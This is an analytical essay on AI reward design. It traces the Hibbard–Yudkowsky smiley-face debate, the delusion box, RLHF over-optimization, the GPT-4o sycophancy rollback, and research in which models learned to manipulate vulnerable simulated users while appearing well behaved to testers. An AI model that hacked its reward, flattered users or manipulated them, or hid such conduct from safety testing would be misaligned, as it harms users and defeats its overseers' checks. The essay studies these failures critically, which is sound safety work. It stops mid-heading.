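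A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many internal connections. The Army wanted one that could detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of each set until it labelled all of them correctly. It then labelled the other half correctly too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

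The story may be apocryphal. Yudkowsky wrote in a note that he could not find a first-hand report of it, but that failures of this type are a serious concern for people who build neural networks.

He then asked whether a network trained to distinguish smiling faces from frowning ones would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling people. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. As in the tank story, the machine would pass every test its makers gave it, because during its development it could produce smiles only by doing what they wanted. It would fail once it had the technology to make smiles in other ways, and by then it would be intelligent enough to prevent anyone from correcting it.

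Hibbard objected on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed to use networks like the Army's. He also thought that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, programs would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. In his public reply, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even a simple neural network could learn the difference.

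A machine could learn to tell smiley faces from happy people if someone gave it labelled pictures of both. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that nobody would think of doing so in time. He argued that a young machine cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so its trainers never get the chance to label that result as a mistake. Once it is superintelligent, their frowns count for very little against an enormous number of smiley faces. He also thought that a galaxy-sized network would have made the same mistake about the tanks. In his view, people would call this stupid only because they were comparing the result with what they had wanted, an error he admitted making for some years.

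### What Hibbard withdrew and what he kept

Yudkowsky had asked Hibbard which of his old ideas he now rejected. On 7 June Hibbard named only the hard-wired recognition of humans and their emotions. He kept long-term human happiness as the basic reward, and still believed that reinforcement learning was critical to achieving intelligence with a feasible amount of computing.

The smiley faces had not persuaded Hibbard, and Yudkowsky concluded that Hibbard had not "taken alarm" at the old design. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between that design and the relearning version of 2004. He kept the 2001 quotation because he thought no paragraph in the later paper would introduce the idea as clearly. A note in the published chapter describes the newer design and directs readers to Hibbard's reply.

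Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to choose between two claims: that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendly intelligence. He thought the tank story was an example of the first kind of failure, which is harmless because an unintelligent machine is no threat. He also argued that the failure of one weak algorithm proves nothing about a framework that could use many others, including some not yet invented.

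Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he did think reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence, but he expected Hibbard to count any missing ingredient as part of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky's chapter was about failures of friendliness. He had already complained that Hibbard could escape any criticism by appealing to some other algorithm without describing it. By that standard, he said, he himself could claim that a Friendly AI needed only a computer program and dismiss the question of which program as an implementation issue.

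Both complaints were reasonable. An old neural network is poor evidence about algorithms that do not exist yet, but Hibbard could not point to an algorithm that avoided the problem. He relied on the example of the human brain, which he believed to be a reinforcement learner that can obviously tell a person from a smiley. The brain is evidence that such a learner can acquire human categories, but it is weaker evidence about a machine without the brain's other motives.

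If Yudkowsky could not prove that reinforcement learning always fails, Hibbard wanted him to attack a strong version of the proposal that met six conditions. The machine had to recognise humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how to do so as people changed. It also had to model each person and how people interact, and follow Hibbard's rules for counting the dead, combining people's happiness and giving extra weight to unhappiness.

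Yudkowsky compared this to "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He did not explain why in any detail, but some arithmetic supports him.

Illustration 6: mannequins and the average. Suppose that the first condition fails and the machine counts a smiling mannequin as a person with the top score of +10. It kills all 8 billion people, counts each at −10, and doubles this to −20 because unhappiness has extra weight. It then builds 10¹⁸ mannequins. Leaving out people who had already died, the average is

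(10 × 10¹⁸ − 20 × 8 × 10⁹) ÷ (10¹⁸ + 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.9999998.

The machine would prefer this world of mannequins to any world of real people whose average happiness was even slightly lower. There are so many mannequins that the penalties for death and unhappiness barely affect the result.

The dispute therefore depends on the first condition. Hibbard had asked what would go wrong if all six conditions held, and in that case the machine would not mistake a mannequin for a person. This was a fair way to test the later conditions, but it could not answer the smiley-face objection, because Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to meet the first condition, and Hibbard assumed in his list that someone had met it.

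### Telling things apart and sorting them

On 12 June Yudkowsky explained why he thought recognising smiles was a hard problem even for a superintelligence. He agreed with Hibbard that any such machine could tell a smiley from a human face. Any computer can do this by comparing the strings of 1s and 0s that make up the two pictures. This is *discriminating* between them, whereas *classifying* them means deciding whether they belong in the same category, and that depends on what the category is for.

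For example, a librarian can easily tell a cookery book from a novel about a chef. But she can't determine whether they belong on the same shelf by examining them more closely, because that depends on whether the library sorts by subject or separates fiction from non-fiction.

Yudkowsky made up an example in which a machine is trained on 15 items that people have labelled, 3 of them smiles. After it becomes superintelligent, it encounters 18 new items. In the table, the first rule counts only smiles on human faces, and the second counts anything shaped like a smile.

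| Items | Number | Human smiles only | Anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | | |
| Human smiles | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12 | No | No |
| **New** | | | |
| Human smiles | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Smileys | 3 | No | Yes |
| Dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | 13 | No | No |

Both rules classify all 15 training items correctly, so no test on those items can show which rule the machine has learned. They also agree on 15 of the 18 new items, differing only on the 3 smileys, the items a machine could make in vast numbers.

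Many other rules are possible. Each of the 18 new items can be classed as a smile or not, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort them, and every one is consistent with the training labels. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) does the same calculation for black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, so the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

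A machine that learns from a few examples must therefore favour some rules over others before it starts. Researchers call this preference its *inductive bias*. Yudkowsky feared that a machine's bias would not match what its makers had in mind. The enormous number of possible rules means that the labels alone cannot settle which one the machine learns, but it does not show that the machine would pick a bad one. A child faces the same choice and usually learns what a smile is from a few examples. Only experiments on real systems can establish how closely a machine's preferences resemble a child's.

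Yudkowsky also reversed the tank story. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect tanks from the same photographs and labels, they would have thought the network just as stupid. Nothing in the photographs indicates which of the two categories is right.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that even people's own categories depend on their purposes. Hibbard was sure that a smiley is not a smile because he knew what he wanted his machine to do. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that nobody has considered. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute in the United States. A machine trained only on examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have learned whether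 switching off life support was murder, because the Greeks had no life support and never had to decide.

### Rewarding agreement with people

Hibbard gave his best answer on 15 June. He wrote that people rely on shared categories to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for doing so. People would still disagree about ambiguous cases, but almost everyone agrees about what is human and would not include a molecular smiley face.

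Rewarding a machine for agreement deals with Yudkowsky's 18 items quite well. The machine can ask people what they would think of a smiley, or predict their answer from everything else it knows about them, instead of guessing from 15 labels. The training data no longer has to include every strange thing that a superintelligence might build.

Yudkowsky had replied three days earlier. A machine can count signs of agreement only if it can recognise them, and something other than agreement might produce the same signs. In place of smiley faces, he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard had moved the problem from recognising happiness to recognising agreement. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured the machine making copies of something it classified as programmers, all agreeing that hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, were happy.

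Hibbard did not answer the point about the speakers directly, but his 2004 design gave him two possible answers. It counts only the agreement of recognised humans, so a speaker would first have to pass as a person. It also rewards the processes that control the machine's behaviour for happiness rather than agreement, so building speakers would not directly increase their reward.

But the processes that act in the world would benefit if people could be persuaded to call something easy to provide "happiness". Suppose the machine can give people either satisfying work, which is difficult to provide, or a mild sedative, which is easy. At first people say that sedated patients are not really happy. If the machine can change their minds with advertising, its other processes will learn the new definition, and it can then earn its reward by sedating real people, without needing counterfeit ones.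 To prevent this, a designer would have to reward the machine according to what people thought before it influenced them, or remove its incentive to influence them in some other way, and Hibbard's proposal did neither.

So relearning was an improvement, and Yudkowsky was wrong to see no relevant difference between the two designs. A machine of the later design could at least learn that a smiley did not count as happiness. What it learned after that would depend on whether people remained free to disagree with it.

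### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Both men sometimes conflated whether the machine knows what people mean by "happiness" with whether that knowledge affects what it tries to do.

A salesman who earns a commission on every contract may sign up customers who can't pay, even though he knows his company wants customers who can. He does this because his commission rewards him for signatures, not because he has misunderstood the company.

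When Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of a contradiction, he confused whether a machine would understand its makers' wishes with whether it would act on them. A machine of the 2001 design could know that a smiley is not a person, and even that its makers would be horrified, but this knowledge would not change the fixed program that supplies its reward. Hibbard made the same mistake on 8 June 2006, when he asked Robin Lee Powell why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could see they would not want. The difference between Powell and the machine was that Powell cared about people's wishes. Later in the exchange, Hibbard said he was open to the idea that a superintelligence might need motives besides concern for human happiness.

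When Yudkowsky told the tank story, he did not separate the question of whether a machine could learn the wrong category from the question of whether it would still act on that mistake after it knew better. The network in the story knew nothing about tanks beyond what it could get from 100 photographs. A superintelligence could read about tanks, and would soon realise what the researchers had wanted. The story shows that a simple program can learn the wrong category, but it does not answer the second question. For that Yudkowsky needed a separate argument: "The AI *is* the code." No separate machine reads the code and sends it back if it contains a mistake, so if the code rewards smileys, the machine will work to produce smileys.

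The next table applies the two questions to three designs. The third is what programmers jokingly call a DWIM instruction, for "Do What I Mean".

| What earns the reward | Could the machine know that people meant something else? | Would knowing this change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a fixed program (2001) | Yes | No |
| The output of a program that keeps learning from people's agreement (2004) | Yes | Yes, while people can freely disagree |
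| Doing what people meant (DWIM) | Yes | Yes, if the programmers defined "meant" correctly |

In his chapter Yudkowsky warned that programmers could get a DWIM ("Do What I Mean") instruction wrong too. If they defined it as maximising their own satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them perfectly satisfied. He claimed only that creating a working instruction of this kind would be a major technical challenge, not that such a failure was inevitable.

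*Magical Categories* raises a different objection. Suppose Hibbard taught the machine exactly which expressions he would call a smile. The machine would behave well while it was weak, but later it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. This time the machine has classified everything correctly, and the mistake was to reward smiles when the makers wanted happiness. The objection defeats a design that rewards only expressions, but it is much weaker against the 2006 version, in which the machine models long-term happiness and would presumably know that losing their faces would leave people dissatisfied with their lives. That version is more vulnerable to Powell's worry that the machine would change people's brains until they were satisfied.

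A reader of the essay suggested that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the machine's good behaviour. Pleasing its programmers would get the machine very few smiles compared with the number it could produce after a short time copying faces. Once it understood this, its main reason to behave well would be to deceive them. It might tell them that it had grasped the morality behind their training. On this view, a machine that understands what people mean but does not care is more dangerous than one that misunderstands them, because it can tell them what they want to hear.

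Yudkowsky repeated the argument in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, this time supposing that the machine had a million training cases. He argued that if none of them was a molecular smiley face, the simplest rule that fitted them all might still include some smiley the machine could make. If the programmers excluded all the smileys and nanometre-scale dolls, the machine would make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. More data would correct particular mistakes without changing what the machine was trying to maximise.

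He thought people resisted this conclusion because they imagined a ghost in the machine, a sensible being who reads the program and refuses to carry out foolish instructions. In an earlier essay, *Ghosts in the Machine*, he had used the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why no such being exists. Deep Blue found better moves than its programmers could have, but every move resulted from a chain of causes that began with their code. Common sense would have to arise in a machine the same way. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he was still using the smiley faces, and wrote that programmers get what they programmed but "not necessarily what we wanted".

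### Loosemore's defence

Richard Loosemore of Wells College defended Hibbard's side at an AAAI symposium in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). The title refers to the idea that a machine told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore thought Hibbard's reaction to the smiley faces was quite reasonable, and agreed that a machine could not be so intelligent and so foolish at once.

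Loosemore proposed a way to give the machine common sense without assuming an inner mind that already understood its programmers. A separate part of the program, the "checking code", would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but then warned that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why the machine would do that before checking with them if its instructions were to check first.

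He had found a real weakness in Yudkowsky's example, which assumes that the machine is trying to maximise approval. Rewiring brains is an efficient way to do that. If the machine may do nothing without approval, it needs approval to rewire anyone. But an instruction to act only with approval is also difficult to write. A machine that asked permission for every movement of a motor would be useless, so the programmers would have to decide which actions required it. They would also have to prevent the machine from misleading them when it described its plan.

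Loosemore's main argument was that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities might be wrong and that it sometimes had to stop reasoning before it had finished. It should therefore take its programmers seriously if they told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error. He wrote that to believe in the scenario, one has to imagine the machine replying, "I don't care." He thought it was a logical contradiction for such a machine to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they were not.

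There is no contradiction if the machine distinguishes mistakes about the world from its makers' mistakes in choosing its goal. A machine whose goal is to make smileys should heed a warning that its smiley factory will explode. But if told that its makers never wanted smileys, it can accept this as true and carry on, like the salesman. Hibbard's 2003 argument against Schoon implies that only another value could make the machine care about its makers' mistake.

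Loosemore also blamed the disaster scenarios on one type of design, in which a machine reasons logically from explicit goals. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Motives would be spread across the whole system, so no single wrong definition could determine its behaviour. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as existing swarm relaxation intelligences, and observed that nobody had ever built a logical machine with human-level general intelligence.

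A machine with many motives might well be less likely to go wrong because of a single mistake, but that is an argument against Hibbard's draft rule, which allowed only one initial value. The seven billion people are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they inherited their motives from evolution, and some of them ignore other people's wishes despite understanding them very well. Loosemore expected that even a badly designed logical machine would notice the flaw and redesign itself to be safe, but it would do so only if it already had a reason to repair the flaw.

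## What later work shows about machines that learn to please people

### The delusion box

After 2006 Hibbard kept looking for a safe goal to give a superintelligent machine, but he focused more on how the machine might cheat. He began with the *delusion box*, which Ring and Orseau introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box lets a machine rewrite its sensor data before receiving it. In the same way, a night watchman who is paid for every hour his screen shows nothing wrong could point the camera at a wall instead of guarding the building, and still earn the money.

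For a reinforcement learner, the reward is part of the incoming information, so the machine can use the box to give itself the highest reward possible. Ring and Orseau calculated when it would do so. Let the highest reward be 1 per step, let *r* be the average reward the machine expects without the box, and let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The machine will therefore use the box once

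*p* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the machine needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become almost certain by exploring its surroundings.

Ring and Orseau argued that machines built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would also use the box. Only a machine that sought knowledge would usually leave it alone, because observations it had made up would teach it very little.

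In 2003 Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine would not resort to drugs or mannequins. But Ring and Orseau modelled their machine on AIXI, a theoretical learner with unlimited computing power, and using the box would not stop it from reasoning or learning about the world. They argued that, under certain conditions, it would behave exactly like a machine whose only purpose was to preserve its own program, because only a change to that program could end its perfect reward. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued similarly that AIXI would take control of its own reward.

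### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed scoring a machine on the state of the world, as its simulation model represents it, instead of on what its sensors report. He used his dogs as an example. He could not see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this judgement on his mental model, which he had a motive to keep accurate because he cared about the dogs. This explains human motives better than his 2003 remark about his wife's voice.

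A *utility function* gives each possible history a score from 0 to 1, and the machine acts to make its future scores as high as possible. In slightly simplified notation, Hibbard's function is

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *v*(*h*, *z*).

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every possible *z*. The others are:

- *h*, a history of what the machine does and observes
- *q*, the machine's model of the world, which is the most probable explanation of its experience so far
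- *z*, one possible course of events in the model, including events that the machine cannot observe
- *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*), the probability of *z* given the history and the model
- *v*(*h*, *z*), the score if *z* is what really happened.

One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a guessing game. A switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The machine earns 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can be sure of the next setting three times out of four, and the formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The other time it has to guess, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Its average score is therefore

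(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875.

If the machine feeds itself a false picture of the switch, it loses track of the real switch and its average score falls to 0.5, so it keeps watching the real one. A machine scored on the picture would feed itself a false one, because it could then make the picture match every prediction and score 1 each time.

Hibbard had two such examples and no general proof. He also pointed out that the machine has a reason to keep observing the world only if it can't predict everything, because otherwise it would lose nothing by covering its sensors.

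The new utility function answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since a machine would gain nothing by showing its camera a picture of a smile. But the machine would still have to work out which things in its model were happy people. Hibbard suggested giving it a description to match, which might include text, images and sounds. For example, the machine might score 1 when a particular man, John Smith, is healthy. Hibbard assumed an algorithm could find the right match, though he acknowledged that it might sometimes find none. He did not discuss what would happen if it found the wrong one. Yudkowsky's mannequins were real objects, so a machine that matched them to its description of happy people would build them even if it saw the world perfectly.

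### Letting people judge the future by their present values

In his next paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which won the Institute's prize, Hibbard replaced the description with values that the machine would learn. He compared this to automatic translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had become more accurate than programs that followed rules written by linguists. He thought the same might be true of human values.

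People are also bad at describing what they value. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book that expands on these papers, Hibbard (2014) recounts experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many happily explained why they had preferred it.

A machine must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful machine is unsafe until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore divided the work between two machines:

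1. The first machine observes people and builds a model of the world that includes each of them. It never acts. Many separate, less powerful programs talk to people on its behalf, each to only one person, so that none of them learns enough about society to threaten it.
2. The second machine acts. It uses the model to simulate possible futures, lets a simulation of each person explore them, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores.

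If the simulated people judged each future by the values they would hold by then, the machine could raise its score by changing them. In the book, Hibbard admitted that his 2001 proposal had the same fault and "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". A drawing shows a machine performing brain surgery on the man it is supposed to help. Hibbard's remedy was to have people judge the future by their present values.

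Suppose the machine can either find Ann satisfying work or operate on her brain so that she is content with anything.

| Ann's future | Score by her future values | Score by her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The operation | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A machine that uses her future values will operate, and one that uses her present values will find her the work.

This answers Powell, who expected Hibbard's machine to switch on people's pleasure centres. It also removes the incentive to persuade people to accept a lower standard of happiness, which the 2004 design had left in place. Filling the world with mannequins would not help the machine either, because its designers would give it a list of the people whose judgements count, and hardly any of them would give such a world a high score.

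The machine would still have to keep learning people's values as they changed. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if machines went on serving values that people had abandoned. But a machine that judges everything by today's values has a reason to prevent the next update to its values. Hibbard recognised this conflict and proposed a more complicated machine that would take the updates into account when it predicted its own future scores.

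In the book Hibbard also dropped the rule that machines should maximise the happiness of the worst-off, partly because it did not work for people who were inconsolable or dead. He proposed instead adjusting each person's score with a curve that is steep at the bottom and flatter at the top, then taking the average. If the curve were a square root, raising someone's score from 0.04 to 0.09 would increase their adjusted score by 0.1, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.86 would increase it by less than 0.03.

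Hibbard admitted that he could not prove the second machine would avoid all unintended behaviour, but argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible score. This argument depends on the simulated people answering as the real ones would. The machine picks the highest-scoring future from a vast number, so if its simulation of Ann scores a few strange futures too highly, it may well pick one of those. Hibbard assumed that a machine more intelligent than people would simulate them accurately enough.

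In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) found ideas very similar to his own in a new book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and saw this as a form of vindication. Russell also wanted machines to start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from behaviour, and he suggested showing people films of possible future lives. Russell's agreement makes the general approach more credible, but it does not show that the simulated people would be accurate.

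### How developers train systems on human approval

The systems that developers actually built are closer to Hibbard's 2001 column than to his later papers. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) divides the usual training that follows into three phases:

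1. The language model learns to imitate good answers. At OpenAI, people write these answers, according to a company account that Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.
2. People judge the language model's answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements.
3. The language model tries out answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

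The reward model does the job that Hibbard gave to a program that recognised happiness, but the two designs differ in several ways.

| | Hibbard's 2001 design | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Signs of happiness in faces, voices and body language | Predicted approval of an answer |
| Whose reactions count | Everyone's | Those of the people who judge the answers |
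| How far ahead it looks | Years | Usually one answer or conversation |
| When the reward applies | Throughout the machine's life | During training |
| Limit on pursuing the reward | None | Often a penalty for moving too far from the original model |

A chatbot is usually rewarded only during training, so in ordinary use it behaves in ways that were rewarded earlier. Experiments on chatbots can therefore show what habits a reward for approval produces, but they are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that continues to pursue the reward.

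### What happens when a system trains too hard

A reward model sometimes gives a high score to an answer that people would dislike. The more a language model is trained to get high scores, the more likely it is to produce such answers. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing the human judges with a program, which they called the gold-standard reward model. They used its judgements to train a second reward model, an imperfect copy of the first. They then optimised language models to score well on the copy and checked the results against the gold standard. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold-standard score.

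They also found a formula for the gold-standard score:

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the size of the copy and the amount of data it learned from. A larger α means training helps more at first, and a larger β means the copy's errors outweigh the gains sooner.

Illustration 8 shows the effect of training too long. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the logarithm is natural. The true score is 2.0 at distance 1 and peaks at about 2.7 at distance 2.7. By distance 5 it has fallen to about 2.0, and at 7.4 the entire gain is gone. A developer who watched only the copy's score might see it rise the whole time.

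Gao and his colleagues found that larger language models performed better overall but over-optimized by about the same amount. This is some evidence against the fear that a more capable learner will always exploit a flawed reward more severely, though all their models were far from superintelligent. Penalizing a model for moving away from its original version did not measurably improve its gold-standard score at a given distance from that version. The judge that gave this score was a program standing in for people, so the experiment measured only the gap between two programs.

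Some newer methods train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. The models still over-optimized, and the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a simpler curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. So removing the separate program that Hibbard's 2001 design required is not enough to prevent over-optimization.

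Researchers have tried other remedies. *PIRA* (2025) reports that combining several reward models gives only partial protection, while keeping the language model close to its training data often prevents it from performing as well as it could. Another approach, retraining the reward model, resembles the relearning that Hibbard proposed in 2004. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, as a central concern of this kind of training. It advises developers to check a finished system against human judgements not used in training.

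### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the new version tried to please users in unintended ways, by flattering them and by encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

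OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some testers thought the new version seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for flattery. The company also compared the two versions on real users, who liked the new one, and went ahead with the release.

This partly fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a machine trained to please people would pass its makers' tests and fail later. But he expected a silent failure that nobody could correct. In this case some testers had noticed something wrong, users complained, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. A flattering chatbot cannot stop its makers from replacing it, so the episode is better evidence that such a machine can pass its tests and fail later than that its failure would be silent and impossible to correct.

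The episode fits Hibbard's warning about discount rates more closely. A user who wants to quit his job may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls the plan brilliant, then regret quitting six months later. OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which is almost what Hibbard asked for in 2004. This is hard to do because the company receives the thumbs-up immediately but may never learn that the user regretted quitting.

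### Models that manipulated the users who would let them

Models trained on users' ratings can learn worse habits than flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

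Suppose that a model behaves badly only with vulnerable users, who make up 2% of all its users, and that a safety tester reads its conversations with 30 users picked at random. The chance that none of the 30 is vulnerable, and so that the tester sees only good behaviour, is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

The experiment used simulated users, so it does not show how often the same tactics would work on real people. It does show that a model can learn to treat users differently depending on whether they can be manipulated. The model does not need a plan to deceive its makers, because training strengthens whatever works on each kind of user. Hibbard's 2004 design assumed that people's agreement would keep the machine's idea of happiness correct. In this experiment, the models won some users' approval by manipulating them, and training rewarded that approval in the same way as approval won honestly.

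### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Hibbard was right, however, that programs would learn ordinary human concepts. If someone asks a current chatbot whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be full of happy people, it will say no and explain why. It learned the difference from an enormous amount of human writing, much as Hibbard's comparison with translation had suggested, and nobody had to label the smiley faces in advance.

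Language models have learned from so much text that they usually classify things as people do, at least in ordinary cases. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a machine might learn the wrong rule from its labelled examples.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that specifying human values is easier than he claimed. They reason that if a language model can judge an outcome roughly as a decent person would, developers could use its judgements as the reward for a more powerful machine. Yudkowsky and his supporters reply that a machine can know what people value without pursuing it, and that everyone should have expected a superintelligence to understand people.

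The reply does not work as a defence of Yudkowsky's example with 15 labelled items, because that example was about learning the wrong category. But Williams and Carroll's experiment supports the distinction between knowing and wanting. Their models had to read people well to pick out the vulnerable users, and they used this skill to manipulate those users. OpenAI also blamed GPT-4o's flattery on the rewards the company had chosen, which would have been the same even if the model had understood flattery better.

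Under the critics' proposal, the machine would earn its reward by satisfying a judge that understands people. But the judge would be a reward model, and training would push the machine to find answers that the judge wrongly approves. A judge that is right about nearly every ordinary case might still be wrong about the strange ones that a superintelligence could create. Developers can correct such mistakes if they notice them in time, but they can't rely on the machine to point them out.

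## Could inspectors enforce a rule about what a machine values?

If a machine will not point out the mistakes in its own goals, someone else has to find them, and Hibbard proposed that government inspectors do this. Yudkowsky denied that officials could judge a machine's safety from its design. Hibbard answered that the public already relied on officials to do this for nuclear power.

On 26 May 2003 Hibbard called the idea that all government officials were stupid "an ignorant prejudice", citing the Manhattan Project's staff as a counterexample. He put the burden of proof on the designers and also expected safe machines to check later designs. He thought a safe machine might ask for such a review if it concluded that people would be happier that way.

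Hibbard thought inspectors had to check a machine's values rather than follow its reasoning. He accepted that nobody could trace or predict its detailed thoughts, but he thought anyone could predict that it would try to satisfy its reinforcement values. Similarly, a passenger who knows that a taxi driver is paid by the mile can expect a long route without knowing anything else about him.

Inspection would not work on a design without reinforcement values, but Hibbard thought every intelligent machine had some. He based this view on the human brain and on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that considers every possible explanation and favours the simpler ones. He regarded even human consciousness as a shortcut that makes learning from reward easier.

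Even if he was right, inspectors would also need a way to find out what a machine's values are. The comparison with nuclear power is weak here. A reactor inspector can use known physics to calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting from a design what values a learning machine will end up with, and officials can't make up for that by being clever.

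### What Sotala and Yampolskiy made of regulation

Eleven years after the draft rule, Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville surveyed the proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), they cited Hibbard's 2005 essay and credited him with a call for international regulation, but complained that he "does not go into much detail". They did not list his 2003 draft among his works, so they were not judging its threshold, chips or inspectors.

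They gave several reasons to doubt that regulation would work:

- There is no clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, so it is hard to define what the law should cover.
- One country that refused to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe.
- AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, which makes a secret project harder to detect.
- Developers who regard the rules as an annoyance may obey only the letter of them.

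The last of these resembles Yudkowsky's argument about unwilling developers. On the third, the two authors noted that advanced research tends to need large investments, which governments might notice without mass surveillance. They were "generally supportive of regulation", because many technologies have come under international control and an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not claim to know which kind of regulation would work best.

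Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also covers a proposal similar to Hibbard's plan for machines to check one another. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a chain in which people verify a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, that machine verifies a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that the chain has to start with a trustworthy machine, which might be no easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. In Hibbard's version, human inspectors have to make sure that the first machine is trustworthy.

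They were more critical of the value that Hibbard's inspectors would have enforced. They judged that reinforcement learning was safe only while people could stop the machine from getting its reward in unwanted ways, and they pointed out that Hibbard had retracted his own early proposals. Such retractions are a problem for any law that specifies a value. If Congress had enacted the draft in 2003, inspectors would have required a trained recogniser of happiness for three years before Hibbard withdrew the fixed version of it in 2006. A legislature can amend a law, but someone may already have switched on a machine that complied with the old version.

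### Why an inspector cannot read a goal in the code

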